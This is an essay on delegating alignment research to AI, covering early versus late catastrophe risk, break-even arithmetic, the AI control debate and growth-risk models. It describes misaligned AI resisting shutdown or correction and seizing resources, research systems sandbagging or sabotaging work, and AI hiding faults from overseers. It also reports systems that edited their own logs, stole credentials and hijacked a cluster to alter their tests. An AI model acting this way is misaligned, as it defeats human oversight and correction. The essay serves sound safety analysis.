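# Near-term and delayed catastrophe when powerful AI is used to speed up alignment research

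## The proposal to let AI do alignment research, and the two catastrophes at stake

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with something else. Developers do this imperfectly for current systems, and nobody knows how to do it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Several companies trying to build superintelligence therefore plan to give much of the problem to AI. In this approach, called automated alignment research, AI systems would propose, run and judge much of the work under some degree of human supervision.

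The AI systems that would help most with alignment research are powerful ones, and nobody will be sure they are aligned when they start work. Using them risks a catastrophe early on, and relying on poor work from them risks one later, so it is unclear whether delegating the research makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes when it happens.

### What a misaligned superintelligence could do

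Most of the difficulty is in telling what an AI would do if it could get away with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, with "knowingly" used in a very broad sense. An AI agent that burns out a power line because it had no information about overdue maintenance has made a mistake, whereas one that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and that pass human checking, is misaligned. Ordinary testing copes fairly well with mistakes, since nothing in the system works against the test. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives another reason why good behaviour in training is weak evidence. He points out that more capable systems meet situations less and less like those they trained on, and that people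 need them to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising.

The bleakest account of what follows from failure is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have spent two decades on the technical problem. *The Problem* argues that a system that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep steering toward an outcome when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale. When an opponent blocks one plan, it computes another, without any feelings about the opponent. On this account, if a superintelligence steers toward an outcome its developers did not intend, it has reason to forestall both a shutdown and a correction to its goal, since either would prevent that outcome. Energy, materials and control are useful for almost any goal, and humans need the same resources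 and could build a rival system. Humans would then be in conflict with a system that outperforms them at science and strategy, and they could die without any malice on its part, for instance as a side effect of industry that makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Extinction is the most extreme catastrophe. Most writers on the subject also count it as a catastrophe if people survive but permanently lose the ability to correct or remove the AI systems that run the world.

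Nobody has measured how likely any of this is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure for advising governments, and on another occasion said the risk was more than 50%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats their argument as unproven, which seems right. But even a risk well below Hinton's lower figure would be worth a great deal of work to reduce, and the practical question is whether people or AI should do that work.

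### Leike's proposal and the superalignment team

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that researchers build a "minimal viable product" for alignment. The start-up term means the smallest version of a product that does its job. On this view, researchers need one system that is aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research on its more capable successors, rather than a solution for every future system. The natural candidate is early transformative AI, which would be about as able as the best humans and could greatly speed up research, but would be much weaker than superintelligence.

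Leike began with the possibility that humans cannot fully solve alignment without help. He argued that an AI could help without being cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let organisations get more alignment research done by spending money on computing power. Judging an idea is also often easier than having one, so a person who could never think up the best of a million proposals might still recognise it.

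The argument depends heavily on that last premise, because a million proposals are no better than a hundred if people cannot tell good alignment research from bad.

Leike also acknowledged that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up alignment research could speed up machine-learning research even more. He argued that machine-learning research would by then be getting automated anyway, so the alignment project would not change the overall pace. If he is right, alignment researchers would not be causing the acceleration, but it would be just as dangerous.

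OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problem and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI explained that existing training methods depend on human supervision, and that humans will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team would therefore build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at enormous scale. To align that researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate work too difficult for people to judge, and automated searches to look for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its methods caught them.

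The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever left and Leike resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). One of them said nobody had settled whether 20% meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team never got the resources to find out whether AI can do alignment research, so the episode doesn't test that, but it does show how a company can announce such a plan and then withhold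 the resources it needs.

OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team was gone. In September 2026 Pachocki named building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as OpenAI's top priority. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports with alarm that OpenAI aims to have that researcher by March 2028. Piper objects that there are too few people to monitor as many AI researchers as the companies hope to run, so faster research necessarily means less oversight. For now, people are still heavily involved. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale or pause. The company also reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

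### Why not leave the research to people?

The usual reason given for letting AI do alignment research is speed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on the alignment problem, describes human researchers as "slow, and scarce, and (relative to advanced AIs) dumb". That would matter less if AI development also moved at human speed. Suppose the remaining capabilities work and the remaining safety work would each take people ten years. If AI does the capabilities work ten times faster while people do the safety work, developers could build superintelligence after one year, with a tenth of the safety work done.

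The acceleration has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer that quarter merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity. Human code review has also become a bottleneck there, which is more telling. Shah and colleagues conclude that if automated research sets off a runaway acceleration, people will have very little time to notice and fix problems, and AI may have to take on more of the safety work.

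Carlsmith also argues that first building a safe AI researcher of top-human ability could make aligning superintelligence more feasible, not only faster. Building the researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could align superintelligence on their own could also build the researcher, then finish the job with its help. But people might be able to build only the researcher without help. This argument about feasibility is hard to fault, but it leaves out the risk of having very capable systems that may not be aligned do sensitive work. People who could have succeeded without those systems would have run that risk for the sake of speed.

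An obvious alternative is capability restraint, Carlsmith's term for slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. He supports restraint but doubts that the world will manage very much of it, so he thinks developers should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, even though he finds several ways of failing plausible. The leading laboratories broadly agree. OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing such automation directly, while Google DeepMind treats it as one possible use of its safety methods. MIRI's leadership calls plans to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence "unsound" and wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence. Connor Leahy and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture object, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that the strategy "has an ordering error", since people must achieve alignment before they can safely use AI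 to achieve it.

The supporters are more cautious than that list suggests. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a pause that each side can verify.

### Two ways to trade one catastrophe for another

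A medical analogy helps distinguish the two dangers. A patient needs a heart operation, and the surgeon first wants to map the arteries with a catheter. This test makes the operation safer, but it occasionally kills a patient.

Early risk is the probability of catastrophe from the AI systems that do the research, while they do it. In the medical case, it is the chance that the patient dies in the test. Late risk is the probability of catastrophe from the more powerful systems that developers build afterwards, given that the world survived the early period. It corresponds to the chance that a patient who survived the test dies in the operation. Total risk is the probability of a catastrophe, early or late, and corresponds to the chance that the patient dies from either procedure. A sensible patient accepts the test if it lowers the total risk of death.

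In one form of the trade, developers knowingly accept an early risk to lower the late one. An AI capable enough to give real help with alignment may also be capable enough to disempower humanity, in which case people would need to have aligned it already. One of the main disagreements between Carlsmith and the critics is whether an AI could give useful help without being able to disempower humanity. The research setting adds to the risk because it puts these systems close to the code and computers that produce their successors. Piper reports that existing systems, sometimes without being told to, have edited their own logs to hide their activity, stolen credentials, and taken control of the cluster they were running on to change the tests meant to assess them. None of this came near a catastrophe, but it makes it harder to treat the early risk as zero.

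In the other form, the early period passes without disaster. The research systems never try to seize anything, but their research is inadequate, and developers rely on it to build a later system that causes the catastrophe. This can happen even if no person or system intends harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which reports experiments on failures that benchmarks can measure, cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. The danger therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system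 more aligned. An experiment can come out wrong in a way that people notice, but the main check on much conceptual work is that people think about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak test.

A misaligned research system could also lead to the same outcome, since it might hold back its best work or sabotage it. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common and less understood until people lose control.

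Even honest and competent alignment research gets its evidence from systems too weak to take over, while its conclusions have to hold for systems that could. In the discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared this to raising a dragon in a city. However long the owner studies the harmless infant, the lessons must work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. A critic replied that a change of circumstances proves little by itself, since a machine built in an American factory usually works in Australia too. This critic was more worried about an AI that works against its overseers, because it would hide its faults until it could safely reveal them. That possibility seems to be the right focus for the disagreement. It also means that a research period without visible problems is weak evidence of good research, because bad research could look the same.

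A developer can also take on the full early risk and get research that does little to reduce the late one.

The length of the early period also matters because it affects both state risk and transition risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A family in a house with faulty wiring, for example, runs a small risk of fire every night, so their total risk grows the longer they stay. Transition risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "step risk", is the one-off risk from taking a step such as launching superintelligence. More time to prepare can reduce this risk, just as spending an extra ten minutes checking a parachute makes the jump safer.

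Running dangerous research systems month after month is mostly a state risk, and launching superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. But switching on a new research system for the first time is also a transition, and the world might remain vulnerable after superintelligence arrives. State risk can also come from outside the laboratory. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, including systems that can break into all but the most secure infrastructure. Such dangers are a reason to move quickly, while the danger of the launch is a reason to wait, provided that the extra time goes into research that works.

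## How an early risk and a late risk combine into total risk

Simple arithmetic shows how much early risk is worth accepting for a given improvement in late safety. The calculation divides the future into an early stage, when developers use early transformative AI for alignment research, and a late stage, when they build superintelligence. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this division in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), though he admits that it is oversimplified.

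Write p1 for the early risk and p2 for the late risk. The probability of surviving both stages is

(1 − p1)(1 − p2).

With an early risk of 10% and a late risk of 20%, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Adding the two risks would give 30%, which is slightly too high because the late risk applies only in worlds that survive the early one.

Wentworth also considers a longer chain, in which each generation of AI has to help align the next. Each generation adds one factor to the formula. Five generations with a risk of 10% each leave a 59% chance of survival.

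### How much early risk is worth taking

Suppose that people could skip the early stage and do the alignment research themselves, in which case they would face only the late risk p2. If they use AI, they add an early risk p1, and the extra research lowers the late risk from p2 to q. Using AI improves the chance of survival when

(1 − p1)(1 − q) > 1 − p2.

Dividing both sides by 1 − q and solving for p1 gives

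p1 < (p2 − q)/(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the break-even early risk. If the late risk is 40% and AI research would cut it to 20%, the break-even point is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Research systems with an early risk of 10% would then raise the chance of survival from 60% to 72%. But if the same systems do mediocre research and lower the late risk only to 35%, the chance of survival falls from 60% to 58.5%. At an early risk of 10%, the research has to bring the late risk below one third to improve the chance of survival.

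Using AI for alignment research breaks even if it adds a 25% early risk and cuts the late risk from 40% to 20%, because some of the worlds that suffer an early catastrophe would have suffered a late one anyway. Out of 100 worlds without AI research, 40 suffer a catastrophe, all in the late stage. With AI research, 25 suffer one early, and a fifth of the other 75, or 15, suffer one late. The total is still 40, but 25 of the catastrophes now come early, which is worse if people would rather have the extra years.

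The effect is much stronger for pessimists. Someone who thinks AI research would lower the late risk from 99% to 98% should accept an early risk of up to 50%, because the research would double the chance of surviving the late risk from 1% to 2%, and a 50% early risk would only cancel that gain. Someone who expects a fall from 10% to 9% should accept only about 1.1%. MIRI's leaders are nearly as pessimistic as the first person and still reject the plan, but they compare it with a worldwide halt, which changes the calculation.

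Some planners propose accepting more risk early to reduce the risk later. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have drafted an alignment roadmap for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. In a passage quoted in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), they write that overall risk "is probably minimized by accepting some loss of control risk" at the earlier stages. If the company uses months of its lead pausing at a weaker system, it will have less time to make sure that a stronger one is safe to put in charge of building its successors. Greenblatt and Larsen also write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their plan.

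### Why the larger risk matters more

Wentworth uses the two stages to criticise AI control, a field that develops safety measures meant to prevent a catastrophe even if an AI is misaligned and tries to subvert them. He considers 2–20% a reasonable estimate of the chance that early AI schemes against people and succeeds. But he thinks most of the danger comes later, mainly because early AI may produce bad alignment research that looks good. He concludes that control research can't do much to reduce total risk.

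One reader in the comments liked the model, wanted it to have numbers, and made some up. The early risk is 10% and the late risk 99%, so the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter then assumes that a billion dollars roughly halves the odds of catastrophe at whichever stage it goes to:

| Where the billion dollars goes | Early risk | Late risk | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
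| Nowhere | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| AI control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment of superintelligence | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |

In this example, money does 18 times as much good when spent on the late risk as on the early one. The total chance of survival is the chance of surviving the early stage multiplied by the chance of surviving the late stage, so doubling either chance doubles the total. Alignment spending doubles the late-stage chance from 1% to 2%, which raises the total from 0.9% to 1.8%. Control spending raises the early-stage chance from 90% to 95%, which raises the total from 0.9% to only 0.95%. Even removing the early risk completely would raise the total only to 1%, because 99 of every 100 worlds that control work saves from an early catastrophe suffer a late one.

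The commenter still wants to spend billions on both. Raising everyone's chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points would save about four million of eight billion people in expectation, at $250 per life, even before counting future generations. The commenter concludes that the model is no case against control research, which is fair if there is money for everything worth funding. But Wentworth's complaint is about which problems deserve scarce research effort, and the 18 to 1 ratio supports his view. That ratio depends on the commenter's assumption that the two fields are equally neglected and equally tractable. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied to Wentworth that he saw no convincing argument for giving it less than about 20% of all safety research effort.

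The same arithmetic applies to any set of dangers when humanity has to survive all of them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. They also worked out how best to divide a budget when each dollar buys a fixed improvement in the chance of surviving a risk. A risk deserves more money when its current survival chance, divided by the improvement per dollar, is lower.

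Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. The participants responded fairly well to how much good the money would do, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the task in terms of survival did not help, and neither did telling participants by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans with the overall risk under each, so that nobody has to compare the projects one at a time. The participants were members of the public rather than policymakers, but the advice is sensible for AI too, because a laboratory that reports only how safe its research systems are leaves out the larger part of the total risk.

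The higher the late risk, the more a reduction in it matters compared with an equal reduction in the early risk. In the commenter's example, cutting the late risk by a percentage point lowers total risk 90 times as much as cutting the early risk by a point. If the late risk were 40%, it would lower total risk only one and a half times as much. Control work could then easily be the better use of effort, provided that a point of early risk takes less effort to remove.

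### The choice of baseline

The break-even formula compares AI research with an alternative, and people who agree on every risk can still disagree about what that alternative is. The plan with an early risk of 10% and a late risk of 20% gives a 72% chance of survival. The table compares it with three alternatives, using figures invented for illustration.

| What happens without the plan | Assumed risks | Survival | Is the plan better, at 72%? |
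| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 10% from all other dangers | 90% | No |
| A long pause, with research by people alone | 5% from other dangers during the pause, then a late risk of 15% | 81% | No |
| Rivals build superintelligence regardless | Early risk of 10%, late risk of 40% | 54% | Yes |

If nobody ever builds superintelligence, the late risk from AI is zero, so only danger from other sources could justify taking an early risk from AI for the sake of survival. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that forgoing superintelligence is no "risk-free baseline", because humanity would still face some existential risk. Bostrom expects that risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear, and thinks an aligned superintelligence might reduce it. He also counts the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Those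 deaths matter a great deal to the ethics of the choice, but they don't affect whether humanity survives. On survival alone, the plan in the table would be the better choice only if the other dangers exceeded 28%, which is a lot to assume.

A long pause is harder to judge because its early and late risks could both vary widely. Research by people alone might take decades, during which other dangers would accumulate and the pause might break down. If those problems carried a 15% risk and the research left a 20% late risk, the chance of survival would be 68%, and the plan would be slightly better.

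Companies usually assume the third baseline. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that, given the competition and the lack of regulation, developers can't count on having time to gain a deep understanding of AI before they start using early systems. If rivals will run equally dangerous research systems anyway, the early risk is the same on both sides of the comparison, so any reduction in the late risk is an improvement. Even the mediocre research that lowered the late risk only to 35% becomes worthwhile, because its 58.5% chance of survival, though lower than 60%, is higher than the 54% under this baseline.

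This argument is convenient for a company that wants to go ahead, and every company in the race can make it about the others, but it is sometimes true. A single laboratory may be unable to bring about a pause, while a government might be able to negotiate one. The laboratory's plan could therefore be its best available option and still be much worse than what the government could arrange.

Estimates for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) show how much the judgment of a plan can depend on the alternative it is compared with. In this scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so a permanent halt is not its main point of comparison. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated the chance of avoiding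 a misaligned takeover for three courses the world might attempt from early 2029. His estimates were 72% for a slowdown that both countries can verify, 40% if the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, and 25% for a race at nearly full speed (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026).

Spending the lead is 15 points better than racing and 32 points worse than the verified slowdown. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that the slowdown is substantially better than the alternatives he scored. The slowdown still allows AI to match top human experts by 2035, so its 72% is not an estimate for research by people alone.

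Nobody knows which of these worlds will come about, so one can also average over them. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts the possibilities by political will. He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Charbel Raphael lists these risks with a probability for each scenario, and the probability-weighted average is about 38%. More than half of that comes from one scenario, in which a small team inside a company tries to reduce the risk with little support from its leaders. The average is useful as a forecast but is a poor baseline for anyone who can influence which scenario happens.

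### Links between the stages

The survival formula holds even when the two stages are related, as long as p2 is the late risk for worlds that survived the early stage. But we can't assume that the late risk stays the same when the early risk changes.

A shared cause behind the early and late risks makes little difference to total risk. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with no risk at either stage, or hard, with an early risk of 20% and a late risk of 40%. The average risks are 10% and 20%, as before. The chance of survival is 74%, compared with 72% if the risks were independent, because both risks occur only in worlds where alignment is hard.

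Effects of one stage on the other matter far more, and commenters on *The Case Against AI Control Research* describe several. Shlegeris points out that escaped AI systems might force developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided building. He also thinks that bad research is probably much harder to catch when the AI producing it is scheming. In both cases, control work in the early stage would lower the late risk as well. Another commenter worries that control could instead raise the late risk, because if it prevents every minor disaster, people may never become frightened enough to take the larger danger seriously. Shlegeris answers that this would count against alignment research too, and that control might catch an AI misbehaving, which would also be a warning.

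With a late risk of 99%, even a slight effect of this kind outweighs the direct benefit of control. If halving the early risk also lowered the late risk to 98.5%, survival would rise to 1.4%, compared with 0.95% from the direct effect alone. If halving the early risk instead made people complacent and raised the late risk to 99.1%, survival would fall to 0.86%, which is worse than doing nothing. That increase of a tenth of a percentage point would be too small to measure, yet it reverses the conclusion. Elga and colleagues assume independent risks and steady returns on spending, so their rule for dividing a budget doesn't settle such a case.

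The probabilities are guesses. EleutherAI notes that estimates of the chance of an AI takeover run from under 1% to over 99%. Even close collaborators differ widely. Greenblatt, who later wrote *AI 2040* with Lifland, puts the risk at 7% under the most cooperative plan, while Lifland's figures give 28% for a broadly similar one. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduces his own calculations by recommending "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

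The break-even test is especially sensitive because it depends on the difference between two guesses about the late risk. Accepting a 10% early risk to cut the late risk from 40% to 30% raises the chance of survival from 60% to 63%. If the research only cuts the late risk to 36%, accepting the early risk lowers the chance of survival to about 58%.

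## When faster progress lowers total risk and when it only changes the date

The break-even test takes the early and late risks as given, however quickly the world moves from one stage to the next. But AI that does research will speed up much more than alignment work, so it matters whether speed is dangerous in itself. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who works for the investment firm Situational Awareness, argue that it usually isn't. They consider technology in general, from nuclear weapons to engineered pathogens, and conclude that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should typically want faster progress. Their mathematics is sound, but AI may well violate its assumptions.

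### Risk per year and risk per level of technology

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The area under the hazard curve, which plots this rate over time, is the cumulative risk, X. The probability of survival is e^(−X), which extends the two-stage formula to a great many short stages. If the hazard rate is 1% a year for 20 years and practically zero afterwards, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82%.

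Humanity can survive indefinitely only if X, the hazard rate added up over all time, is finite. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes X infinite. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is under 1%. So if today's technology carries any risk, stopping progress forever makes a catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

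Now suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. One can then add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and dA/dt is the speed of progress at that level. Dividing by the speed gives the time the world spends there. Faster progress shortens the time at each level without changing the hazard rate, so it lowers X. In the example with 20 dangerous years, doubling the speed cuts them to ten and raises the chance of survival from 82% to 90%.

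People living through such an acceleration might see the hazard rate rise, because the world would reach more dangerous levels sooner. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this is an "illusion of risky growth", since the world would have passed through those levels anyway and now also leaves them sooner.

Suppose a company's automated alignment research systems add a small risk every month they run, and their work leads to a safe superintelligence that removes the danger. In the model, doing the same research in half the time would then roughly halve the early risk.

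That hope depends on the end point being safe. If the hazard rate never falls fast enough, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration can't make the catastrophe more likely, but it can make it happen sooner. A society stuck at a technology level with a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that rushed ahead to a permanent rate of 1% would last about 100. Both have a zero chance of surviving forever, so their total risk is the same, but hardly anyone alive would consider them equally good. A permanent acceleration, by contrast, can sometimes make an infinite X finite, and so make survival possible.

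### One-off risks and the danger of crowding

Much of the danger from AI is transition risk, which comes from launching new systems. The economist Charles Jones has modelled technological development as Russian roulette, in which each new technology carries its own chance of catastrophe. In this model, the earlier chain of five AI generations with a 10% risk each has the same 59% chance of survival whether the launches take five years or fifty, so going faster changes only the date of a catastrophe. Stopping after the second generation would raise the chance of survival to 81%, but delaying the other three would leave it at 59%.

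The delay doesn't change total risk because the model assumes that each launch is equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to speed, so the risk per level is proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Jones's model. Faster progress lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. With ζ equal to 2, doubling the speed makes the hazard rate four times as high for half as long, which doubles X.

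Crowding is likely to be dangerous in AI. Developers learn about each generation by studying and using it, and they will learn less if the next one arrives a few weeks later. Faster research also means less human oversight, as Piper objected. If crowding raised the risk of each of the five launches from 10% to 15%, the chance of surviving all five would fall from 59% to 44%.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate minimises risk and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the revision's passage on crowding. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk while lowering state risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

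An example shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose a stretch of AI development takes a year at the current pace, and the state risk is 1% a year. At that pace the experiments add another 0.25%, and ζ is 2.

| Pace | Time taken | State risk | Risk from experiments | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 2 years | 2% | 0.125% | 2.125% |
| Current | 1 year | 1% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Double | 6 months | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
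| Four times | 3 months | 0.25% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Ten times | 5 weeks | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The safest pace is twice the current one. Going four times as fast is no safer than keeping the current pace, and going ten times as fast doubles the risk. These conclusions depend entirely on the invented figures. If the experiments added 4% at the current pace instead of 0.25%, the safest pace would be half the current one.

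If the safest growth rate is above zero, that rules out only a permanent standstill. The safest rate may still be far below the world's current rate, in which case slowing down to it would lower total risk. 2PM misses this possibility when it concludes that caution "must be expressed in steering and reinforcement, not in braking".

### Will a richer world be a safer one?

Moving faster through dangerous levels of technology helps only if the later levels are safer. Many writers on existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that they mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that the hope can look naive if technology has so far made the world more dangerous, and they spend much of their paper trying to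 defend it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety is a luxury. They imagine a planner who decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate, for example by banning risky technologies or paying for systems that detect pandemics. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth comparatively little, so the planner accepts new dangers as they arise. As people get richer, each further improvement in their standard of living matters less to them and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The hazard rate rises at first and then falls, following what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from a similar idea about pollution, which rises early in economic development and falls once people are rich enough to care about it.

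The planner's efforts give a positive chance of survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises. Economists measure this with the parameter γ (gamma). When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an additional unit falls by about γ%. In the model, the chance of survival is positive if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow because the total hazard over time is infinite. Economists often estimate γ to be between 1 and 2.

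Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The hazard rate starts to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small because the leap skips only ten years of low annual risk. An increase of little more than one percentage point in the risk from launching superintelligence would cancel it.

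Policy can also reduce the danger of running many experiments at the same time, because some safety measures cover many of them at once. Monitoring wastewater can give early warning of a leak from any number of biology laboratories, so it is better value when more laboratories are working at once. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own. AI safety has both kinds of measure. A better method for detecting deception might work on every system, but each system's research must be checked separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

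Assuming this planner is too optimistic for AI. There is no single planner, and a company or government that fears its rivals may spend little on safety however rich it becomes. The wealth effect is also slow. In the simulation, the hazard rate starts to fall only after decades of ordinary growth, while AI could go from top-human ability to superintelligence in a few years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential risk even by conventional standards.

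Critics had raised some of these points about earlier drafts, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. A commenter on the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suspected that faster growth squeezes the hazard curve sideways but also stretches it upwards, so that the area under it stays about the same. This is what happens in Jones's model. Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts, in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, found some common objections weak and some less common ones strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of the paper. Another post in their series, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, discussed what would happen if risk depended on the rate of technological change.

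Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ζ to answer that question in the 2024 version, but this weakens their conclusion because the effect of speed on transition risk becomes ambiguous. Thorstad had also criticised the model in an earlier draft, and they reply that the current model withstands the criticism. They have shown how a time of perils could end, but not that this one will.

### When technology speeds up and safety does not

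So far, acceleration has meant moving faster along a fixed path, with safety measures arriving sooner in step with the dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only the dangerous technology speeds up. The hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2), whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is

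(1 + t)^(k−2).

The paper leaves k general, but two example values show how it affects survival. With k = 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). The area under this curve is X = 2, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5%. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5), the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The table gives the chance of surviving up to a given time, with time in arbitrary units.

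| Time | Survival with slower technology (k = 0.5) | Survival with faster technology (k = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 99 | 16.5% | about 1 in 66 million |
| Forever | 13.5% | 0% |

The hazard rate falls towards zero in both cases, but with faster technology it falls too slowly, so a world can become safer every year and still be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

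Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example does not include faster safety progress, but we can add it. If the safety factor falls as (1 + t)^(−3) while technology grows with k = 1.5, the hazard rate is again (1 + t)^(−1.5). X returns to 2 and the chance of survival to 13.5%, so the additional safety work only offsets the faster technology. If the safety factor instead falls as (1 + t)^(−4), X drops to two thirds and the chance of survival rises to 51%.

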